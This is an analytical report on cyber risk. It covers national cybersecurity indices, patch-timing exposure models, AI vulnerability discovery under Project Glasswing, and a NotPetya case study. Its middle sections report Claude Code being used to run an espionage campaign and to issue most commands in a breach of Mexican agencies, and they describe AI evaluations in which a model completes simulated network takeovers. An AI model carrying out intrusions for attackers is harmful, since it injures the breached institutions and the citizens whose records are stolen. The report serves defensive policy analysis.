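Keister also noticed that after critics showed few "failed" states threatened anyone, writers applied the same fear to "fragile" and "weak" states, and then to regions and slums inside otherwise working states. She thought all these labels reflected a Western preference for one kind of government, in which a single bureaucracy controls the whole territory.

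*The Fallacy of the 'Failed State'* (Call, 2008) listed six serious problems with the term "failed state" and related terms, and concluded that analysts should drop them. Treating poor countries as threats has practical consequences. Soon after becoming president in 2017, Donald Trump banned immigration from seven Muslim-majority countries in conflict, on the grounds that it endangered American security. Patrick found that fighters had mostly travelled the other way, from the West and middle-income Arab countries into the war zones.

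Call still thought the countries themselves needed attention. In *The Lingering Problem of Fragile States* (2016), he agreed that the failed-states idea lumps together places as different as Syria, North Korea and Haiti and probably deserves to be retired. But he counted 30 to 40 fragile and war-torn countries, mostly in the Middle East and Africa, and by June 2016 a record 65 million people had fled their homes, 25 million more than a decade earlier. Patrick likewise reports that by early 2017 Syrian refugees made up about a quarter of Lebanon's population.

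Call and Patrick disagree more about distant countries. Call describes fragile states as the main home of terrorist groups, international criminals and epidemics such as Ebola, but his article proposes policies and doesn't test that claim against stronger states. Patrick compared weaker and stronger developing countries, so his evidence on this point is better. He argues that what happens in many war-torn states often stays there.

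Specific gaps, such as a clinic without electricity, are problems whatever label a country is given. Call proposes describing states by their separate gaps in capacity, security and legitimacy, though he concedes that capacity is hard to measure because the result depends so much on how people define it. Organisations that score countries today mostly take this narrower approach, measuring preparation for one kind of danger at a time.

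### What the cybersecurity scores count

The ITU's index covers 194 countries and measures what governments have committed to do. According to the ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), each government names an official who fills in a questionnaire and attaches evidence. ITU staff check the answers, and the official can then contest the result. If a country doesn't reply, the staff complete the form from public sources. Experts nominated by governments recommend how much each question should count, and the ITU averages their recommendations.

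The questions fall under five headings: law, technical bodies, government organisation, training and awareness, and cooperation. In the latest edition, which uses data from 2023 and 2024, the average country scored 65.7 out of 100. Data-protection rules were in force in 151 countries, and 139 had an active computer emergency team, but only 104 had rules for protecting critical infrastructure. Countries did best on law and worst on technical bodies and training. The ITU placed 46 countries in the highest of its five tiers.

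A country can pass a law without enforcing it. Pakistan and Bangladesh are both in the top tier of the ITU's cybersecurity index, but in 2005 both were in the bottom fifth of the World Bank governance ranking that Patrick used in his first article. Their governance may have improved a great deal since then, or they may have written good cybersecurity strategies while their other institutions remained poor. We can't tell which from the index alone. Cosmas Zavazava, who runs the ITU's development bureau, wrote in the foreword that commitments aren't enough without good implementation, and that gaps persist between rich countries and the poorest, landlocked and small island states.

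Adding up the marks also hides weak spots. Suppose that the five headings count equally and that a country gets full marks on four of them and nothing for its technical bodies. It would score 80, well above the world average, but have no technical body to respond if hackers shut down the power grid. Adding up marks treats security as a sum-rule good, like the townspeople's wall, even though an attacker looks for the weakest point.

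The ITU planned to collect data for the next edition between August and December 2026 and publish it in late 2027. Until then, the latest scores will predate the most capable hacking models.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* draws on a survey of people instead of governments. In *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026), Akshay Joshi, who heads the Forum's cybersecurity centre, says that 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk and 77% reported a rise in fraud and phishing. He also describes a widening gap in resilience between regions and between large and small organisations, which he attributes partly to a shortage of skilled staff.

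Surveys like this pick up problems that laws and strategies miss, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the same survey, 73% said online fraud had affected them or someone in their network during 2025. If each respondent had ten acquaintances in mind, and fraud affected people independently, a rate of about 11% per person would produce that figure.

### Do such scores predict anything?

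One of these indices, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score in its 2021 edition was 38.9 out of 100. The United States ranked first in 2019 but went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. By December 2022, countries with higher scores accounted for most of the world's six million recorded deaths. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer report in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that some critics took this as proof that preparedness measurement needed to be rebuilt from scratch.

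Recorded deaths were a poor measure, however, because they depend on how old a population is and how completely its government counts deaths. Imagine two countries of 10 million people, in which the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of other infected people. In the older country, a fifth of people are over 65. Half the population catches the virus, 54,000 die, and the government records every death. In the younger country, 3% are over 65. A weaker response lets the virus infect 80% of the population, and about 19,800 die, but the government records only a quarter of those deaths. The country with the stronger response therefore has about eleven times as many recorded deaths.

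In July 2023 researchers from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that helped create the GHS Index, published a comparison of pandemic death rates adjusted for under-reporting and age. According to the GHS Index's summary, the vast majority of countries that entered the pandemic with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared ones.

The charity had an interest in that answer, but other researchers have partly confirmed it. The Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand blames the early findings on poor data, bad timing and the different strategies that countries chose. When researchers separated 49 islands from 145 other countries and territories, they found that higher scores went with much better health outcomes in the non-island group, but the link was weak among islands. The index gives islands too little credit for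 being able to close their borders.

When researchers compare like with like, the index predicts how well a country protects its own people, and a country with a low score is a likely target. Whether that country will infect others depends instead on how many people travel through it and how honestly its government reports an outbreak.

Checking the ITU's scores against recorded breaches would run into the same problem. Countries with capable emergency teams and laws that make companies disclose breaches will find and report more of them, so a raw comparison could easily make the best-defended countries look the most vulnerable. No one has a cyber equivalent of excess death counts to correct for this.

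### The security divide

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has made the most specific recent case that poorer countries are weak points. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could widen the security gap between advanced and developing economies. Banks everywhere run on mostly the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so a bank in a poor country is about as exposed to a flaw in them as a bank in a rich one. But the bank in the poor country usually has less money for defence, and its supervisors have fewer staff to check its work.

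Banks in developing economies are slower to install software fixes. Some of the delay comes from staff shortages and poor routines, even when a large software company releases the fix promptly. These banks also rely more on small firms for custom-made programs, and those firms take longer to repair them.

AI makes this delay matter more, as a hypothetical example shows. A software company publishes a fix for a flaw. A large bank installs it in three days, and a small bank in a poorer country takes 40. If attackers need 60 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack, both banks install the fix in time. If AI cuts the 60 days to five, the large bank is still safe, but the small one is exposed for 35 days.

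Adrian and colleagues list two mitigating factors. AI tools are less effective against bespoke systems, which fewer people have studied, and a bank that can't fix a program can use compensating controls, such as cutting the machine off from the internet. The first factor may not last, since they warn in the same note that advanced AI can find flaws in old and specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. Bespoke software also comes from the small suppliers who are slow to repair it.

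The IMF bases its case on the structure of the industry, not on measured patching times in richer and poorer countries. Its case fits both the view that the danger lies in shared hubs and the view that it lies in weakly protected institutions. A failure in the software that banks share would hit rich and poor banks together, while the divide between countries affects which banks recover late. A bank that stays vulnerable for an extra month endangers others if it can send them payments or log in to their systems. Otherwise, it mostly endangers its own customers.

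### Who gets the best defensive tools

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for repairing important software before attackers could obtain similar tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that the scheme had 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. It adds that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and that the institute published an evaluation.

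Those left out responded according to their bargaining power. The European Union held talks with Anthropic and had an offer of access by early June. OpenAI, a rival American company, decided to give the European Commission access to OpenAI's restricted cyber model. Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world. Most other governments had neither access nor an offer of it, and worried about depending on American firms for their security.

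Chatham House saw two options for these countries. One was to align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment to a company in return for its technology. That might bring benefits, but it would not guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis. The other was to bargain together, building on an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. That network shares information about AI risks but has no power to act on it.

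By the end of 2026 the rules on access had loosened. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. An emergency team in Kenya no longer has to wait for an invitation, but it still needs the American company's approval and staff who can use the tool. Adrian and colleagues note that defensive AI works well only with good data, well-connected systems and sound management, and poorer institutions are short of all three.

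Outsiders also benefit from Glasswing, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But few flaws have been repaired so far. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Software written for a single bank or ministry is unlikely to be on the list.

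### Weak organisations in rich countries

National scores are a poor guide to how well the hospitals, town councils and small firms inside a country are protected. Britain is in the ITU's top tier, but in May 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and reached more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months earlier.

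Hospitals are slow to update their systems for understandable reasons. A scanner may run on software that its maker no longer supports, and taking it out of service means cancelling patients' appointments. A town council has to weigh a security specialist's salary against care for the elderly and road repairs, and voters are more likely to notice the repairs.

Small organisations that lack staff often hire the same contractor, which can turn many minor weak points into a single larger one. In August 2019 criminals locked the files of more than 20 local governments in Texas in one attack, after getting in through a company that managed their computers. The company was small, but all of those towns depended on it, and ranking countries or towns by vulnerability would not have revealed that.

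Finding such contractors requires a record of who depends on whom. Adrian and colleagues report that even in banking, which governments supervise closely, monitoring of critical suppliers is at an early stage, with few standard measures and coverage that varies by country. Banks and their supervisors may not know which suppliers most of the industry relies on until one of those suppliers fails.

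## How AI changes the way in

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, then work out how to break into machines that still run the old version. The owners of those machines have to install the fix before attackers get in. AI can speed up both sides, since a model that finds flaws can help people exploit them or repair them.

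### The race after a flaw becomes known

The time to exploit is the interval between the public disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack. How much a short interval matters depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose an organisation takes m days on average to fix a machine, and an unfixed machine is equally likely to get its fix on any day, however long it has waited. If a working attack arrives t days after disclosure, the share of machines still exposed is

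e^(−t/m)

| | Attack arrives after 30 days | Attack arrives after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast organisation (m = 15)** | 14% exposed | 72% exposed |
| **Slow organisation (m = 60)** | 61% exposed | 92% exposed |

The slow organisation has more than four times as large a share of its machines exposed as the fast one when both have a month's warning, but only 1.3 times as large a share when they have five days. Faster attacks therefore remove most of the advantage that good habits used to give. To get its exposed share back to 14%, the fast organisation would have to cut its average from 15 days to 2.5.

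The slow organisation is still worse off, because its machines stay exposed for longer. On average, a machine is open to a working attack for m × e^(−t/m) days. If the attack arrives on day 5 instead of day 30, this average exposure rises from 2 days to 11 in the fast organisation and from 36 to 55 in the slow one.

An intruder may also need only one machine. If the fast organisation has 20 machines and fixes them independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one is still exposed on day 30. Hirshleifer's minimum rule therefore applies within organisations as well as between them, and it matters a great deal which machines outsiders can reach.

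A recent flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, offers a way to check the model. The PHP team released a fix on October 21, 2026, and five days later CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked almost 88,000 websites. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, 96% of sites showed the fix within two days. On cloud servers whose owners had to install updates themselves, 13% did within two days and 23% after two weeks.

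If those owners had kept up the pace of the first two days, as the model assumes, about 60% of their sites would have had the fix after two weeks. The model overestimates how quickly slow organisations act, because in practice a few people install a fix at once and many do nothing for a long time. Two-thirds of the self-run sites were already at least four releases behind when the flaw became known. IPinfo could see only version numbers, and some systems install a fix without changing the number, so it left out versions labelled as coming from such systems.

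The hosting companies are small hubs, and their customers became safe without doing anything. A failure at one of these companies would affect all its customers at once, but this time the central provider removed thousands of weak points in two days.

Some devices no longer receive security fixes. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that about one in five Android devices used for browsing in India runs a version for which Google no longer sends critical system fixes. The maker of a box that controls supermarket refrigerators stopped issuing fixes in March 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that after VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the box, the first attempt to use one came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American flaw database. French investigators had found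 boxes of the same family among the equipment compromised in the sabotage of some 700 supermarkets, which France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attempts that VulnCheck saw came from opportunists unconnected to that sabotage.

### How fast attackers are moving

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time to exploit fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck has measured an even shorter delay since the summer, according to Clubic. The timing of exploitation in 2025 was much the same as in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), so the drop coincides with the arrival of AI systems that are good at finding flaws.

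The figure has limits, though. It covers only flaws that attackers did use, and it starts from the publication of a flaw's official record, which sometimes comes after a public warning. Some of the fall may also be arithmetic, because when researchers publish far more new flaws, a larger share of those that attackers use will be recent, even if no attacker works faster. Garrity's other results are also a reason for caution. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The proportion that they were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

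Google's researchers get a much more alarming result. The average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks begin, on average, before a fix exists. The two results are compatible because Google counts from the release of the fix and takes the mean, which a few very early attacks can lower sharply. If attackers start exploiting five flaws −400, 0, 80, 100 and 185 days after the fixes are released, the mean is −7 days and the median is 80.

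When attackers use a flaw before a fix exists, the formula gives a fast organisation no advantage, because every machine is exposed whatever m is. Good habits help only once the fix is available. Until then, other defences have to limit the harm, and there is less time for those as well. Intruders often pass access to a second group, such as extortionists. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), on the annual report by Google's Mandiant incident investigators, puts the median time before that hand-off at over eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. At that speed, an institution that relies on a person noticing the first alarm will be too late to prevent the hand-off.

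### What AI systems can do in an attack

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 was a marked advance in AI hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results. It was also the first model to finish a simulated takeover of a company's network, a 32-step exercise that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

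A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

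An attack with a 30% chance of success has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the chance is 60%, three attempts are enough to reach 94%. Repeated attempts are risky for the attacker only if someone notices the failures and responds. A bank with staff watching its network around the clock may allow one or two attempts, while a town council where nobody reads the logs allows as many as the attacker can pay for.

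Attackers had begun to use such systems before Mythos existed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run through its Claude Code tool. It disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80 to 90% of the work. The group got into only a small number of those organisations, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

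If people had to do only 10 to 20% of the work, a team of the same size could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The campaign therefore mattered more for cutting labour costs than for its results. Its targets were mostly the kind of organisation that spends heavily on security, and most of them seem to have kept the intruders out.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A second case, an attack on Mexican government agencies, came closer to a weak point. On February 25, 2026, the Israeli security company Gambit Security announced that someone had used Claude to attack the agencies and steal a large amount of tax and voter information, initially put at 150 gigabytes (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). Gambit Security published its full report on April 10, after giving the victims time to respond. According to VPN Central's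 *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026), the full report described an intrusion from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 in which the attacker breached nine agencies and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The attacker had also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

VPN Central describes a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* (2026) puts the total at more than 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that number must include companies, former taxpayers or repeated entries. One person or a handful of people did in about seven weeks what would once have taken a larger team. ThreatCluster reports that outdated security at the agencies was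 a significant factor. Claude Code issued about three-quarters of the commands that the attacker ran on the agencies' machines, but a less capable tool might have been enough against such outdated defences.

The best evidence that the harm spread beyond the government is in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026), which lists ten agencies and one financial institution, starting with the tax authority. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* (2026), a less reliable compilation, mentions a water utility. Neither detail shows that the tax authority's weakness gave access to the others. The attacker could have broken into several badly protected places in turn, without using one to reach another. The stolen records could do later harm, since a fraudster who knows someone's tax details can pose convincingly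 as the tax office. But that would mostly hurt Mexicans, and the case only weakly supports Pauwels's idea of a state that becomes a liability for its whole region.

### Why cheaper attacks matter most for small targets

Cheap labour changes which victims are profitable to attack. The earlier example of the bank and its small supplier illustrates this, with new invented numbers. An intrusion costs a criminal group $20,000 in skilled work for either victim. One attempt in 20 on the bank succeeds and brings in $5 million, so an attempt brings in $250,000 on average. Half the attempts on the supplier succeed, but each success brings in only $30,000, so an attempt brings in $15,000 on average, less than the intrusion costs. The group therefore attacks the bank and leaves the supplier alone.

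If AI does 80% of the work and costs little to run, an attempt costs $4,000. The bank was already worth attacking, but now the supplier is too. If the supplier has a connection to the bank's systems, the bank faces a new risk that its own security spending doesn't address. Being poor used to give small suppliers, town councils and clinics some protection, which AI may take away.

The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach don't test this prediction, because both targeted large organisations with valuable data. The prediction also doesn't account for victims using the same tools to defend themselves. If a supplier uses AI to check its systems every week, its security may improve as fast as attacks become cheaper, but the supplier has to know to run the checks, and someone there has to act on the results.

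### More flaws found than repaired

Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had released fixes for 629 of these flaws.

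VulnCheck's much lower figure of 217 fixes comes from the same source. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which a fix has come out, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has some incentive to interpret the figures dramatically. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have made to their own products.

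Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The later count also includes minor flaws, so the two are not fully comparable. Between the two counts, the number of fixes rose about eightfold, but the number of known but unrepaired flaws rose about tenfold, from 455 to 4,458.

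People are the bottleneck in fixing software flaws, because someone has to reproduce each reported flaw, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Bad reports take up these people's time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Anthropic's scheme, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the first 34 he reviewed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

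A repaired program then has to reach its users. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the number, and that the large batches strain companies' security teams, which often test updates before installing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) reports that 22% of British security chiefs surveyed had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid the monthly release.

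There is good reason to test patches before installing them. IPinfo notes that, according to the director of national intelligence, patching kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the US National Security Agency's internal network in November. An organisation with good backups and experienced staff can risk installing patches quickly, but one without them has sensible reasons to wait. In the exposure model, its m then grows just as t shrinks.

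A slow organisation doesn't have to install every fix quickly. Only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws by October. In June CISA dropped its fixed deadlines and told organisations to deal first with flaws that attackers are using and with machines that the internet can reach. If a slow organisation took an average of 60 days to install most fixes but three days for the few urgent ones, 19% of its machines would be exposed to those urgent flaws in an attack on day 5, instead of 92%. It would need a list of its machines and someone to read the warnings, which many small institutions lack, but this costs far less than installing 1,400 fixes a month at speed.

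### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

So far, attackers have used few of the newly discovered flaws. Researchers published more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic reports that attackers use only about 1.4% of them, a stable share. That is below the 2.7% Garrity reports for the second half of 2023. Garrity also examined 1,061 publicly reported flaws that researchers had found with AI, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Attackers were therefore no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others, and he concluded that the warnings about AI went beyond the evidence.

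The number of published flaws has doubled, so even if attackers exploit a steady percentage of them, more are being exploited. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November 2026, against 884 in all of 2025, though the two totals may not be fully comparable. Additions to CISA's stricter list rose less, from 245 to 283, according to NDTV. The percentage is also uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, declines to calculate it because part of the rise in published flaws comes from a change that let more organisations register them. Attackers also often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so more of the flaws published in 2026 may yet be exploited.

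Garrity's comparison also leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI, because criminals don't register them and credit the model. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed attack on a flaw that had no fix. One confirmed case can't show how common such attacks are.

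One argument that AI favors defenders is that they can search for flaws first. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a search with an earlier model had found. It has argued that AI could eventually end surprise attacks on unknown flaws. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find, and a flaw they have already found becomes less useful once someone repairs it.

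How much this helps depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they rarely do, repairing the flaws that defenders find does little to hinder attackers. There is some evidence that they do overlap. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators everywhere use to log in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Such overlap makes each repair more useful, but it also makes the backlog more dangerous, because an attacker with similar tools may find the 4,458 flaws waiting in maintainers' queues.

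Drew Breunig, cited in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), noticed that the British institute got better results from Mythos the more computing it paid for. If that continues, he argues, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Millions of users can share that cost for a popular program, but a ministry whose software was custom-built by one local firm has to pay alone, and it may not have access to the best models.

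On this evidence, defenders have an advantage in software that has active maintainers and whose users install updates automatically. The advantage shrinks at each step where a repair depends on someone short of time or money, and machines that no one maintains gain nothing from it. AI may therefore make the average system safer while widening the gap between strong and weak ones.

### Ways in that need no software flaw

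An intruder with a valid password doesn't need to exploit a flaw. VulnCheck runs decoy machines to watch what attackers do, and *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attempts to steal passwords and access keys rose from about 1% of the activity VulnCheck recorded in January to between 25% and 35% in September and October. These figures count attempts, not successes, and a single flaw accounted for about two-thirds of October's total. Stolen keys weaken the exposure model's assumption that a machine is safe once it has the fix. If an attacker copies the keys on day 6 and the owner installs the fix on day 20, the keys still work until somebody changes them.

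Since May, attackers have also looked for keys to AI services, mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A thief with one of these keys can run a model at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. A careless small firm could thus supply the means for attacks on strangers, making it a base in a sense Pauwels didn't foresee.

Other intruders get in by persuading someone. They pose as a colleague, a supplier or the help desk, and ask for a password or a payment. The campaign against vaccine transport in 2020 worked this way, before language models were good enough to help much. AI makes such deception easier by writing fluent messages in languages the attacker doesn't speak, tailoring each one to public information about the reader, and copying voices. It can work without any failure in the victim's computers. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company,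 transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-made imitations of colleagues.

It is harder to say how often AI plays a part. Mandiant (2026) found that live voice deception was the second most common way into the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2025, behind software flaws. Particle News' *M‑Trends 2026 Finds 22‑Second Handoffs, Exploit‑Led Breaches and a Vishing Spike* (2026) gives the shares as 32% for flaws, 11% for voice and 6% for email. Voice deception also works with a human caller, and the figures don't separate human callers from AI ones. Fluent machine-written text should help attackers most in email, yet email's share fell. Perhaps filters have improved as quickly as the messages, or attackers have moved to the telephone because email has become less profitable. The figures cover only organisations that can afford Mandiant,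 so they may be a poor guide to breaches at a provincial hospital.

Weak institutions are vulnerable to deception for a different reason than they are to software flaws. The defence costs little, and a poor ministry can adopt it as easily as a rich bank: an employee who gets an urgent request for money hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number already on file. But staff have to do this on every call, including one that seems to come from the minister, and junior staff in a strict hierarchy may not dare to hang up. Criminals who run such deception on an industrial scale also need somewhere to work undisturbed, which depends more on weak policing than on AI.

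## How a breach spreads through software, suppliers and payments

An intruder who gets into one organisation can harm others only if the organisations are connected. They may run the same program, one may depend on the other's deliveries, or one may pay out money when the other sends a message. NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattack so far, began in a shared program for filing tax returns and then harmed more organisations through missed deliveries.

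### From a tax program to the world's ports

Intellect Service, a small Ukrainian company, makes the accounting program M.E.Doc. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it in 2017, according to Cisco Talos, a security research team that helped the company investigate an attack. Anyone who controlled the program's updates could therefore run software on computers in most of the country's businesses.

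The attackers stole an administrator's password. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study, that one of the company's servers had gone four years without an update. The attackers then hid a back door in three M.E.Doc updates, released on April 14, May 15 and June 22, and customers installed them as usual. The back door collected email passwords and each business's official registration number, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It checked a server for new commands every two minutes.

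On June 27 the attackers redirected traffic from M.E.Doc's update server to their own machine and sent out NotPetya, a program that scrambled data beyond recovery. The redirection lasted about three hours and 20 minutes, and Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected outside that window. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but paying was useless because the attackers had kept no keys to unlock the data.

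Inside each victim's network, NotPetya spread by itself using two tools. The first, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had kept secret for five years. Hackers leaked the tool in April 2017, after Microsoft had released a fix for newer versions of Windows. The second, Mimikatz, copied passwords from a computer's memory. NotPetya could enter a computer that lacked the fix, copy the password of an administrator who had logged in there, and use it to get into computers that had the fix. A company that had updated nearly all its machines could still lose all of them, as under Hirshleifer's minimum rule.

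Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa because it filed tax returns in Ukraine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the infected update reached a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office on June 22. An administrator logged in to that server on June 26, which gave NotPetya a password with extensive access rights. The next day it spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes and disabled the network within about an hour. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect it, too long to prevent the damage.

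After the NotPetya attack, 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals had trouble running cranes and gates, and the company took bookings over WhatsApp and private email. NotPetya also wiped all but one of the company's roughly 150 servers that controlled who could log in to what. Any of these servers could restore the others, and the only one left was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline. An employee carried its data to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

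Maersk was a rich company with a known weakness. Its IT managers had warned about old software and the lack of barriers between parts of the network. Staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but it didn't count towards the IT executives' bonuses, and the company never carried it out. The people who would have done the work had little to gain from it, much like the owners of the weak points that economists describe.

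Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, list what eight large listed companies reported losing. The share of assets is calculated from their figures:

| Company | Business | Reported loss | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $670 million | 0.7% |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million | 0.3% |
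| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million | 0.5% |
| Nuance | Dictation software | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million | 0.6% |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million | 0.04% |

Other sources give somewhat different loss figures. Steinberg and colleagues put Merck's loss at $870 million, and Maersk's former technology chief put his company's at $350 million. WPP lost far less for its size than the others, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated.

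NotPetya also disrupted medical care. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of systems for heart care, radiology and surgery for about a week. The hospitals sued Nuance, alleging that NotPetya had reached them through a link between the two networks, but a federal court dismissed the case. Victims harmed through a chain of connections may be unable to make anyone pay for the damage.

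A White House estimate put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. About three-quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine, which was the main target and the place from which the malware spread to other countries. Researchers disagree about whether Russia meant it to spread beyond Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business there, while Crosignani and colleagues describe the wider spread as inadvertent. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the attackers had little control over where it went.

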